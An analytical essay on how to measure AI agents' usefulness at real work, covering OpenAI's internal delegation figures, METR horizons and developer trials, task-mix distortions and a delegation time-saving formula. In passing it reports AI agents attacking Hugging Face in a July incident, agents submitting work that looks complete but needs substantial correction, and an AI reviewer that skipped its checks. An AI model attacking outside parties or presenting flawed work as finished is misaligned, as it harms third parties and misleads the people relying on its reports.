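The projects tested by Mazeika and colleagues cover too little of the market to support their conclusion that most economically valuable remote work was far beyond the agents. The projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. If all categories were equally large, that would be 36% of the platform's work. The agents scored 2.5% on the projects, so their success rate across the whole platform could be anywhere from 1%, if they failed at everything in the other categories, to 65%, if they succeeded at everything there. The researchers also left out work that their grading platform couldn't display, such as back-end development, and programming is among the things agents do best. The agents still clearly failed on the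 projects that were tested.

A launch score from 2025 is a poor guide to agents in late 2026. Even when agents scored near the floor, a second measure, in which graders choose the better of two agents' products, showed newer models steadily improving. One Useful Thing describes GDPval scores, along with METR's and AISI's measures of task length, as growing faster than exponentially. That is possible for task lengths, but a GDPval score is a share of comparisons won, so it can double only once from parity (50%), to 100%. Tech Trenches points out that neither the announcement nor the technical documentation for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, launched in September 2026, included a GDPval score.

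### OpenAI's records of its own researchers' requests

A company can record what its own staff ask agents to do and how often the agents succeed, instead of building a benchmark. In September 2026, OpenAI published such figures for its research organisation, which it defines broadly to include people who build infrastructure or manage projects. It grouped the requests by how long a person would need to complete them and used an AI agent to classify the outcomes. From January to July, success rates generally rose in several of these groups.

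OpenAI excluded requests that the classifier labeled uncertain, so the published success rate doesn't cover every request. Suppose that of 100 requests, 42 clearly succeed, 28 clearly fail and 30 are uncertain. The published rate would be 60% (42 out of 70), but the true rate could be anywhere from 42% to 72%. The uncertain requests may well have failed more often than the rest, because a researcher who gives up on an agent's work often has no reason to record that it failed.

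The September figures also counted a task as a success if a person had to step in. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one intervention. If the success rate had been 40%, for example, the agents would have completed fewer than 20% of those tasks without help. In the same post, OpenAI announced the milestone of an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition lets people steer the agent and sets no success rate, so an agent could meet it and still fail most day-long tasks when left alone.

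In November OpenAI changed its measure to how often agents completed tasks on their own, so these rates can't be compared directly with September's. Between March and October, unaided success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

The success rate also varied widely by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's breakdown with two more figures from a Russian press report, iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

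| Kind of task | Unaided success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (the software that runs finished models) | 25% |

The spread is narrower across broader categories. From August to October, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*. The invented researcher's uneven agent, with 80% on monitoring, 60% on analysis and 25% on infrastructure code, has a similar profile.

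The differences in success between kinds of work may partly reflect task length. If most checks on a training run take minutes and most serving code takes days to write, agents would score higher on monitoring even if they were equally good at both kinds of work on tasks of the same length. Grouping success rates by both kind and length would separate the two effects, although some groups would contain few tasks.

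Classifier errors could also distort these figures, especially when success is rare. Suppose the classifier wrongly passes 10% of failures and wrongly fails 10% of successes. A measured rate of 13% would then correspond to a true rate of about 4%, and a measured 35% to about 31%. Both true rates would be lower than reported, but the improvement between them would be larger. False passes are a real risk because agents at OpenAI sometimes hand in work that looks complete but needs substantial correction, as TechRadar reports. OpenAI calls its measurement efforts preliminary and says that success rates on researchers' requests are complex to develop and validate.

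These figures are closer to actual work than any benchmark, but they cover only the work that researchers chose to delegate. OpenAI's September post divides AI research into six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. If delegated requests represented 40% of research work and agents succeeded at 46% of them, their success rate across all research work would be between 18%, if they failed at everything else, and 78%, if they succeeded at all of it. The true figure would probably be towards the lower end, since people have good reason not to delegate work they expect an agent to fail at.

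The evidence on how agents do at work that people still keep for themselves is mostly personal accounts. OpenAI asked its staff where the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had come from. Researchers who work on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all of them, iXBT reports, while some who work on the first stage said they had developed ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that the agent had contributed important ideas. Such accounts show that agents have some part in choosing ideas, but they don't give a success rate, because nobody counted the bad suggestions.

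### Naam's comparison with the benchmark horizons

Success rates by task length allow a direct comparison with METR's horizons. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam calculates that agents' 80% horizons are about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. The Google figure comes from a chart covering only one period, which Google DeepMind released with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in agents' tools.

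He compares these figures with the horizons expected from the models' capability scores. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubled with each gain of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Extending this trend to the newest models gives a horizon of nearly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its internal figure, and a little over six hours for Google, 41 times its internal figure.

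The expected values are extrapolations. The longest 80% horizon on METR's chart is about four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI's figure is one-fifteenth of that, and Google's is one twenty-seventh. These gaps are smaller than the gaps from the expected values, but they are too favourable to the benchmark if the models the two companies used in October were stronger than Mythos Preview.

The size of the gap depends heavily on whose working time the classifier estimates. METR times skilled people who are new to the task, and Naam notes that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own experts, a task listed at 16 minutes might take METR's testers 160. Correcting for the full tenfold difference would reduce the gaps from factors of 33 and 41 to about 3 and 4, while a threefold correction would leave them at 11 and 14. If the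 estimates describe an ordinary programmer instead, little correction is needed. The size of the gap will remain uncertain until OpenAI has timed people on a sample of the same tasks.

A second difference is that requests in actual work can be vague. METR's tasks state what counts as success, while a busy researcher may type half a sentence and expect the agent to guess the rest. Such requests shorten an agent's 80% horizon more than its 50% horizon. If an agent's success follows METR's curve with a slope of 0.6, and 15% of requests are so unclear or faulty that no agent could satisfy them, it must succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. This makes its 80% horizon five times shorter, but its 50% horizon only one and a half times shorter. If more than 20% of requests were impossible to satisfy, the agent would have no 80% horizon.

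Naam adjusts for this and finds that his overall conclusions hold. But the 80% horizon is so sensitive to the share of hopeless requests that a small error in that share could change the adjusted figure a lot. Nobody knows how often a human colleague would satisfy the same requests, either. If a new engineer misread one in ten of them, counting all such failures against the agent would be unfair, although the employer would have to deal with the failures in both cases.

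OpenAI's published rates show how much depends on the choice of 80%. The table gives the results of fitting METR's type of curve to the two groups of tasks, with each group placed at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success at 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success at 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Slope of the curve | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
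| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 80% horizon for October happens to match Naam's 16 minutes without his adjustment, but the estimate is weak. It projects the curve to tasks far shorter than two hours, and rounding in the published percentages alone could put it anywhere from 12 to 21 minutes. The 50% horizon is much closer to the data, and rounding leaves a range of only 126 to 140 minutes.

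The gap between the benchmark and internal work looks smaller at a 50% success rate. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the best available models can complete tasks that take 30 to 40 hours. If that refers to 50% success, it is 14 to 18 times the implied internal horizon, about half the ratio that Naam finds for OpenAI at 80%. If OpenAI's experts work five times as fast as METR's testers, a gap of about a factor of three would remain.

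The choice of success rate matters even more for the trend. Naam argues that the gap is widening because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts had implied. In the table, the 80% horizon barely changes from March to October, but the 50% horizon grows 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, which is close to recent estimates for METR's benchmark. A flattening curve can produce both results. The agents improved quickly on long tasks, while something, perhaps vague requests or faulty tools, kept them from becoming dependable on short ones. Naam's finding is therefore much stronger evidence of slow progress towards reliable work than of slow progress in general.

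*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model, finds that AI is automating some components of AI research while people remain involved. This is compatible with a short internal horizon, but it doesn't confirm the nine-minute figure, since agents could automate many short components with either a short horizon or a long one.

Selective delegation could bias Naam's figures in either direction. If researchers mainly delegate tasks they expect an agent to manage, the internal success rates are higher than they would be across all the work, and the true gap with the benchmark is larger than he calculates. But trying an agent takes a researcher little time, so someone who runs several at once may also give them tasks that will probably fail and that she would never give a colleague, which would make the rates too low. Both probably happen at OpenAI. The company could find out which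 effect is stronger by drawing tasks at random from everything its researchers do, including the work they keep for themselves, and giving each task to both an agent and a colleague who knows the project.

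## How a changing mix of tasks distorts a trend

An agent's measured success rate can fall even while the agent gets better at every kind of task, because people change what they ask it to do. Suppose the invented researcher's uneven agent improves by ten points at each kind of work over a year. Meanwhile, she starts a project that needs much more infrastructure code, so the split of her hours changes from 50/30/20 to 20/30/50.

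| Kind of work | Share of hours, before | Share of hours, after | Success, before | Success, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 50% | 20% | 80% | 90% |
| Analysis | 30% | 30% | 60% | 70% |
| Infrastructure code | 20% | 50% | 25% | 35% |
| Weighted average | | | 63% | 56.5% |

Anyone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the agent had got worse. This is Simpson's paradox, in which every group moves in one direction but the combined figure moves in the other because the group sizes have changed.

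### Separating ability from mix

A simple formula splits the change in the average into a part due to ability and a part due to the mix:

change = sum(mean weight × change in success) + sum(mean success × change in weight)

Each mean is the average of the values before and after, and each sum runs over the kinds of work. In the example, the ability part is 0.35 × 10 + 0.30 × 10 + 0.35 × 10 = +10 points. The mix effect is 85 × (−0.3) + 65 × 0 + 30 × 0.3 = −16.5 points. The two add up to exactly the observed fall of 6.5 points.

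Here the ability part would be 10 points with any set of weights, because every success rate rose by the same amount. Usually the choice of weights changes the result. If monitoring had risen by 2 points, analysis by 10 and infrastructure code by 30, the ability part would be 10 points with the old weights, 18.4 with the new ones and 14.2 with their mean. Each figure is correct for a different purpose. The mean is a compromise that treats the two dates equally.

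The formula also corrects only for shifts between recorded categories of work. The agent's 60% success rate on analysis came from equal numbers of routine plots (90%) and contradictory results (30%). If the researcher begins to delegate three plots for every contradictory result, the rate for analysis rises to 75%, and the formula attributes all 15 points to ability even though the agent has not improved at either task.

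### Why the mix moves

As agents improve, people give them harder work, which lowers the measured success rate. Suppose the researcher delegates only the kinds of work at which the agent succeeds at least half the time. At first these are monitoring and analysis, and the agent succeeds at 72.5% of what she delegates. When its success rate on infrastructure code doubles to 50%, she delegates that too, and the measured rate drops to 68%, even though the agent's success rate over all her work has risen from 63% to 68%.

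People also stop delegating work that keeps failing, which raises the measured success rate. If the researcher had first delegated everything and then taken back the infrastructure code, the measured rate would have risen from 63% to 72.5% even though the agent hadn't changed. Selective delegation could therefore bias the trend in either direction, as with Naam's figures.

The mix of tasks also changes when agents do work that nobody did before. An agent can check an experiment every few minutes, which no person would bother to do. If the researcher adds 100 hours' worth of such checks to her original 100 hours of work, the agent's average rises to 71.5%, because it is best at monitoring. New work can also be harder. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that over a quarter of what business staff did with Codex was engineering or coding. Their requests may be simpler than an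 engineer's, which would raise the success rate, but a marketer is also less likely to notice that a program is wrong. A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, called the "fraction of work done by AIs" a relatively useless measure, because having AI changes what work a company does. That criticism seems too harsh if the measure gives each kind of task a fixed weight, but it is fair if the weights change with the mix of work.

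Benchmark makers change the mix deliberately when they replace solved tasks with harder ones. An agent that passes 70 of 100 tasks will pass only 30 if the maker replaces 40 of the solved tasks with tasks it fails. The score may then partly recover without any progress. If the maker chose the new tasks because the agent failed each of them once, but it had an even chance on every one, it would pass about half of them at the next attempt. The jump in APEX-Agents scores during 2026 is similarly hard to interpret because Mercor revised the test between the earlier and later scores. Someone would have to run one of January's models on the revised tasks to learn how much the revision contributed.

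Sometimes the mix of tasks changes because people start doing different work. OpenAI reports that the documented time its researchers spent on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September 2026, because of new hires and transfers from other teams. Much of this growth followed the July incident in which its agents attacked the company Hugging Face. If agents are better or worse at safety research than at other research, this change in the work will by itself have shifted their average success rate.

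### OpenAI's delegation shares

OpenAI's September post has the most direct evidence of a changing mix inside an AI company. OpenAI sorted the tokens (fragments of text) that its researchers' coding agents wrote between January and August into the six phases of AI research described earlier. Use grew in every phase. Research and infrastructure code dominated in January, and technical help and monitoring training runs then grew noticeably. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, code was still by far the largest use in August.

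The two uses that stood out for their growth are also the ones at which OpenAI's agents later did best. Unlike the researcher's shift towards work her agent does badly, this growth would, on its own, raise an average success rate. But over the same period, OpenAI's researchers were also delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would lower it.

Token shares are poor weights for calculating either effect, because some work takes far more text than other work. Suppose that, per hour of human work replaced, the researcher's analyses use twice as many tokens as monitoring, and her infrastructure jobs use five times as many. The uneven agent's average success rate is then 48% when weighted by tokens, compared with 63% when weighted by hours. An agent also produces more tokens when it gets stuck and tries again, so failing at one kind of work can increase that work's weight.

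In November, OpenAI compared agents' unaided success in March and October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents, so the figures don't isolate changes in capability. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) takes this to mean that some of the rise may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

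The warning matters because the amount of delegated work grew so much. By October, agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, up from 0.5 earlier in the year, according to iXBT. Even if researchers still delegated everything they had before, and it took the agents just as long, more than nine tenths of October's running time would be additional work. Some of the growth could come from longer runs on the same sort of task, but October's requests are very unlikely to have been the same as March's.

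Shifts between kinds of work probably explain only a minor part of the rise in success on two-to-four-hour tasks, from 23% to 46%, because explaining all of it would take implausibly large shifts. Agents succeeded most often at monitoring training runs and least often at writing code for running finished models, and the two success rates were 54 percentage points apart. If these rates had been the same in March and applied to two-to-four-hour tasks, about 43% of all tasks in that group would have had to move from writing such code to monitoring to produce the whole rise. With the broader categories that TechRadar reports, where communication has the highest rate and building research infrastructure the lowest, 88% of the tasks would have had to move.

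Changes in which tasks researchers choose within each category could explain more of the rise. A researcher who has used agents for months learns which monitoring jobs they handle well, how to split up a long job, and which requests aren't worth the wait. Her agent's success rate then rises in every category without any change in the model. This would benefit OpenAI, but a forecaster who mistook it for growing ability in the model would expect the rise to continue after the researchers had learned all they could.

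### Shares of users and conversations

Data on outside customers have the same gaps. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that, in a sample of individual Codex users, 80.6% had made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than half an hour, and 25.6% had delegated work of more than eight hours. These figures show how many people have tried long tasks, but not how much of the work is long, because a user with one long request in a thousand counts the same as a user who makes only long requests. The percentages can also only rise as the same people keep using the product, even if their habits don't change. A model estimated the task lengths, and the sample was 0.1% of the users who had allowed OpenAI to train on their queries.

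Anthropic's Economic Index comes closer to a set of weights, because it sorts sampled conversations by work task. The January 2026 edition found over 3,000 tasks on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. The ten most common, most of which concern coding, made up 24% of conversations, slightly more than in the September 2025 report. The mix could still have changed a lot between the two reports, because the top ten could be different tasks each time, or the same tasks in very different proportions.

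The other 76% of conversations are spread over about 3,000 tasks, so each of those tasks accounts for an average of one conversation in 4,000. Even a very large sample has few examples of most of them. Anyone tracking success on these tasks would have to merge them into broader groups, and a change in the mix of tasks within a group would then look like a change in ability.

The January edition also found that collaborative conversations, in which people learn, revise or ask for feedback, had grown to just over half of use on Claude.ai. Automated use, in which people hand over the whole task, still dominated among customers who connect their own software to the model. The growth on Claude.ai may mean that people were working more closely with Claude, or that some of them had moved their automated jobs from the chat service to their own software. Because each product has its own statistics,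 such a move would raise the collaborative share on Claude.ai even if nobody had changed how they worked.

### METR's developer experiment

Random assignment normally protects an experiment from this kind of selection, and METR used it to measure how much AI speeds up programmers. Experienced open-source developers listed the tasks they intended to do on their own projects. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI, then compared how long the tasks took with and without it. The first study ran in early 2025. The second began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, and collected more than 800 tasks.

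By February 2026, METR (2026) considered the new results an unreliable signal. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. Random assignment makes the comparison fair for the tasks developers submitted, but it can't correct for the ones they held back.

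In an invented example, a developer has six tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and four that take ten hours each without AI and five with it. AI cuts the total from 70 hours to 50, a saving of 29%. If he withholds from the experiment two of the four tasks that AI speeds up, it finds a saving of 20%. A year later, a better agent needs only two hours for each of the four, so the true saving is 46%. But he is now unwilling to do any of the four without AI, so he withholds them all, and the experiment finds no saving.

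METR concluded that its estimates probably understated the benefit of AI, and expected the problem to grow as agents improve. METR had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which contributed to the problem, but it thought higher expectations of AI were the main cause. Some developers left tasks unfinished when they had to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others said they now attempted different types of task that suited agents. This would undermine even a comparison of complete task lists, because developers with AI would be doing different work from those without it.

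METR's experiment left out tasks that people wouldn't do without agents, so its data lack the tasks agents do best. Records of delegated work at a company like OpenAI probably have the opposite bias, because they leave out the tasks people don't trust agents to do, which are the ones agents do worst.

METR has considered several other designs. Shorter and more intensive experiments, perhaps with better pay, might persuade developers to work with or without AI as assigned. Assigning some developers to do all their work with AI and others to do all of it without would remove the incentive to withhold particular tasks, but would drive away even more of the people who depend on AI. It would also make an effect harder to detect, since developers differ so much in speed. Giving everyone a fixed list of tasks would stop developers from choosing what to leave out, but they would be working on someone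 else's problems, where their knowledge of their own projects would help them less.

### Ways to hold the mix still

The researcher could separate ability from mix if she had both versions of her agent and both years' work. The four combinations give these success rates:

| | Last year's mix | This year's mix |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's agent | 63% | 46.5% |
| This year's agent | 73% | 56.5% |

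The difference down either column is the ten-point gain in ability, and the difference across either row is the mix effect of −16.5 points. The raw trend compares the top left cell with the bottom right one, so it combines the two effects.

The simplest remedy is to apply last year's weights to this year's success rates, which gives 73%. Price statistics long used a fixed basket of goods in the same way. But the weights go out of date, and a kind of work that didn't exist last year has no weight. The method also needs a current success rate for every kind of work, including those that people have stopped delegating, where there may be nothing to measure.

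Chained weights avoid some of this. The evaluator calculates the ability part for each short period, using the average of the weights at its start and end, and adds up the results. Statistical offices chain price indices because people's purchases keep changing, and a new kind of work can likewise enter the chain as soon as it has two measurements. But a chain can drift. Suppose the agent's success on infrastructure code rises from 25% to 45% while such code makes up 20% of the work, which adds 4 points. Because of this improvement, the researcher raises its share to 50% and reduces monitoring's share. Then a faulty update takes success back to 25%, which subtracts 10 points, and she returns to her old mix. The success rates and the mix are back where they started, but the chain has fallen by 6 points. Delegation tends to follow success with a delay, so such errors may not cancel out.

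A frozen task set, rerun on each new model, needs no weights from actual use. OpenAI could save several hundred of March's requests and give them to October's agent. It would have to preserve the code, data and tools as they were in March, run several attempts at each request, and keep the answers out of later training data. People sent March's agent only the requests they trusted it with, so the set would contain little of the work that only became possible later. After a year or two the best agents might pass nearly all of it, and evaluators would learn more about faulty tasks than about the agents from the remaining failures. OpenAI could also run the old agent on new requests to fill in the other column of the table, for as long as it keeps the old model available.

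Random sampling from all of a researcher's work removes the bias from selective delegation, but an evaluator needs about 340 graded tasks at each date to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 63% to 73%. Grading may be the harder part because, as Understanding AI points out, it isn't always clear in real work what needs doing, and people may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well. The mix of tasks in a random sample also changes as the job changes. In the researcher's case, even perfect random samples from the two years would show the misleading fall from 63% to 56.5%, so the evaluator would still have to record each task's kind and reweight the results.

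If a company publishes the whole profile, with the number of tasks behind each success rate, readers can choose their own weights. A lab that mostly writes infrastructure code and one that mostly analyses results could both use the same table. But dividing the data this finely can leave few sessions in each entry. OpenAI's September chart of success rates left out any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. A table with six phases, four length groups and eight months would have 192 entries and need at least 9,600 sessions to meet that minimum. An entry with 50 sessions and a success rate near 50% would still have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

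The frozen set is probably the best of these for measuring ability, provided that the company renews it in overlapping batches and runs old and new agents on both batches. It is a poor guide to how useful agents are now, and the current profile and its weights are better for that.

### What a company would have to release

Outsiders can't yet apply the decomposition to OpenAI's agents. Its token shares cover January to August, its comparison of success by length runs from March to October, and its success rates by kind of task cover 1 August to 18 October. These figures have different units as well as different dates, and a decomposition needs weights and success rates for the same groups of tasks at both ends of the period. To separate ability from mix, outsiders would need:

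- for each month, the number of delegated requests and the estimated human hours in each group, sorted by both kind and length
- the unaided success rate in each group, with the share of uncertain outcomes, from one classifier applied to all months
- an estimate of how much work of each kind people kept for themselves
- results for at least one old agent on new requests and one new agent on old requests, with the software around each model described

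The last item is the most valuable because it covers changes within groups, which a table of categories can't show. Spending figures can't replace the first item. The median OpenAI researcher's agent use was worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October, up 62% from September, but EconoTimes notes that such an increase can reflect more expensive models and changes in how agents behave, as well as more activity.

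Anthropic measures how much of its AI research Claude "leads", and it reported 26% for August. The measure has the advantage of explicit weights. According to The Rundown AI, it weights tasks by human working time, though it relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Outsiders would still need to know whether Anthropic keeps the weights fixed. If Anthropic updates them, each task that Claude takes over will lose weight as people spend less time on it, and the index will understate the change.

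*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, observes that evidence of this kind currently depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. When METR assessed the pace of Anthropic's research in November, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and could help others to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That argument is much weaker for counts of requests in broad categories. Forecasters can't interpret the success rate without knowing what share of delegated hours went to monitoring, and a rival would learn little from that figure.

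## When an unreliable agent saves time

A success rate doesn't determine how much time an agent saves, because its user also has to explain each task, check the result and repair the failures. Suppose a task takes the invented researcher t minutes by hand. If she delegates it, she spends c minutes on instructing and checking, whatever the outcome. The agent succeeds with probability p, and when it fails she does the task herself. Her expected time is then

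c + (1 − p)t

Suppose a person can do a task in t minutes. If she delegates it to an agent, she spends c minutes instructing the agent and checking its work, and does the task herself if the agent fails. If the agent succeeds with probability p, delegating takes her c + (1 − p)t minutes on average. This saves time when c < pt, so the break-even success rate is c/t. For a 60-minute task with 20 minutes of instructing and checking, that rate is 33%. At 80% success, she spends 20 + 0.2 × 60 = 32 minutes on average. At 25%, she spends 20 + 0.75 × 60 = 65 minutes, so she would be quicker without the agent.

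The formula counts only her own time, so c includes the agent's working time if she waits for it to finish, but not if she does something else meanwhile. Even a perfect agent can't bring her time below c, so with these numbers she can work at most three times as fast. If the agent's success rate improved from 80% to 100%, she would save another 12 minutes per task, only slightly more than the 10 she would save by halving the time she spends instructing and checking it.

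### Missed errors, retries and partly useful failures

The basic formula assumes that she notices every failure, tries the agent only once, and can't use anything from a failed attempt. The table changes one assumption at a time and gives her expected minutes for the same 60-minute task.

| Assumption | 80% success | 25% success |
|---|---|---|
| Basic formula | 32 | 65 |
| A failed attempt takes 30 minutes to repair instead of 60 | 26 | 43 |
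| One retry after a failure, with the same chance of success | 26 | 69 |
| One retry, but the agent fails the same tasks every time | 36 | 80 |
| Instructing and checking take 40 minutes | 52 | 85 |
| She misses a quarter of the failures, and each costs ten hours later | 59 | 166 |

Partly useful failures matter most for a weak agent. When the agent succeeds 25% of the time, they turn a loss of 5 minutes into a saving of 17. Delegation would then save time even if the agent never succeeded, because 20 minutes of instructing and checking plus 30 minutes of repair is less than an hour.

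A retry saves time on average under the same condition as the first attempt, c < pt, provided that p hasn't changed after the failure. But p is often lower, because a failure is evidence that the agent can't do the task.

Missed errors matter most because there is no upper limit on the time they can take up later. At 80% success, the researcher misses an error in 5% of all tasks. Her recorded time falls from 32 to 29 minutes per task because she doesn't repair failures she hasn't noticed, but dealing with them later adds an average of 30 minutes per task. If each missed error took only an hour to fix, the total would be 32 minutes, the same as if she had caught every error.

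*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) proposes reporting how much time a missed error would have to waste to cancel the time saved. This break-even figure is the time saved per task divided by the increase in the share of finished work that contains an error. If the researcher makes no errors by hand, it is 31 minutes divided by 0.05, or 620 minutes. For the consultants' brand strategy case, it is only 47 minutes. Consultants with GPT-4 and training in prompting took 26.2 minutes on average, compared with 37.7 without AI, but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred. A company that chose the wrong brand strategy would almost certainly lose more than 47 minutes.

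### How much checking is worth doing

The researcher can reduce c by checking less. Lijo models checking as a search in which each further minute is less likely to turn up an error. Let k be the average time it takes to find an error that is there, R the time to repair it, and D the cost if she misses it. Checking pays only if the agent's error rate is above

k/(D − R)

With k = 5, R = 10 and D = 600 minutes, this threshold is 0.85%. If the agent's error rate q is above the threshold, a user who knows q should check for k × ln(q/threshold) minutes, or about 16 minutes at an error rate of 20% and 4 minutes at 2%. In both cases, errors remain in 0.85% of the finished work. A better agent therefore makes her faster but no more accurate, until its error rate falls below the threshold and she should stop checking. That exact result depends on the assumed search curve. In Lijo's simulations with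 other curves, the share of missed errors changes as the agent improves.

A more robust prediction is that overconfident users look faster but do worse work. With the same numbers, if the agent's error rate is 20% and a user believes it is 2%, she saves 12 minutes of recorded time per task but loses 33 minutes overall, counting the extra errors.

Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, a Claude model that could look up figures in company filings to check short financial briefs. Three in ten of the 40 briefs contained a wrong figure. When the reviewer's instructions gave the true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When they gave a rate of 3%, the reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of the 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. By the time values in the instructions, the reviewer saved 21 minutes per brief and caused 135 minutes of later losses. The test is weak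 evidence about people because it used one model, which was following time values written into its prompt. The reviewer also nearly always checked either everything or nothing, whereas the formula recommends adjusting effort gradually.

### Knowing which tasks will fail

Two agents with the same average success rate can save different amounts of time. The coin-flip agent and the all-or-nothing agent both succeed half the time, so if the researcher delegates everything, a 60-minute task takes her 50 minutes on average with either agent. Once she learns which tasks the all-or-nothing agent can do, she delegates only those, and her average falls to 40 minutes. Her average with the coin-flip agent stays at 50 minutes because its failures are random.

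The same applies to her uneven agent. Suppose instructing the agent and checking its work take half as long as doing the work by hand, so delegating saves time when the agent succeeds more than 50% of the time. The table shows how many of her 100 hours she saves.

| What she knows | Uneven agent | Even agent |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 63% average | 13 | 13 |
| The success rate for each of the three kinds of work | 18 | 13 |
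| Also that analysis splits into routine plots (90%) and contradictory results (30%) | 21 | 13 |

Knowing the three success rates, she writes the infrastructure code herself, because it would take her 5 hours longer with the agent. With the finer profile, she also handles the contradictory results herself, which saves another 3 hours. If instructing and checking took 65% as long as doing the work by hand, the even agent would save no time, while the uneven one would still save 11 hours on monitoring and routine plots. Unevenness therefore helps a user who knows the agent's profile, because she can give it only the tasks where it saves her time.

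These figures overstate how much time the uneven agent saves on monitoring, though, because the researcher can check it fully only by watching the experiment herself. That makes c as large as t, so the agent saves no time at any success rate. She can save hours on monitoring only if she accepts that some faults will go unnoticed.

### METR's developer trials

METR's first trial, in early 2025, is the best-known measurement of time saved (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen developers listed tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each.

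Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

Screen recordings show that developers spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it, and that they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues found evidence for five causes of the slowdown, including excessive optimism about AI, the developers' familiarity with their own code, and the tools' unreliability.

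The slowdown result is out of date because the tools tested are several generations old. The gap between how much people think AI speeds them up and how much it actually does is likely to last longer. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a more robust conclusion than the slowdown, and Lijo's re-analysis supports that caution about the slowdown. The same data give a slowdown of 19% for a typical task but 24% for total hours. With a method better suited to a sample of 16 developers, the interval for the 19% figure just includes zero. The share of tasks on which AI helped could be anything from 3% to 82%, because nobody did the same task both with and without AI.

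In February 2026, METR published estimates from its second trial. Developers who had returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero. METR thinks the true savings are probably larger, because some developers and tasks were missing from the trial. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble recording how long each task took. AI probably began to help the returning developers, but the size of the benefit is unclear from the trial.

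Developers also seem to have had only a limited idea of which tasks suited AI. In the first trial, their time estimates correlated fairly well with actual times, at about 0.6, so they knew which tasks were long, but they were wrong about whether AI would shorten them. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a pseudonymous re-analysis of the second trial, found a speed-up of 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. That difference would show modest skill at best in judging where AI helps, and TFD tried several cut-offs, chose one that gave a larger difference, and gave no margin of error.

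### Trying the model first and repairing failures

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) provides real values for the delegation formula. It calculates what happens if a professional tries a model, reviews the result, and does the task by hand if the result isn't good enough. The tasks took professionals an average of 404 minutes, and graders needed 109 minutes to review a result. A model succeeds if graders prefer its work to a human expert's. The table gives speed relative to working without AI, so a value below 1 means the professional loses time.

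| Model | Success rate | One try, then by hand | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 | 1.39 |

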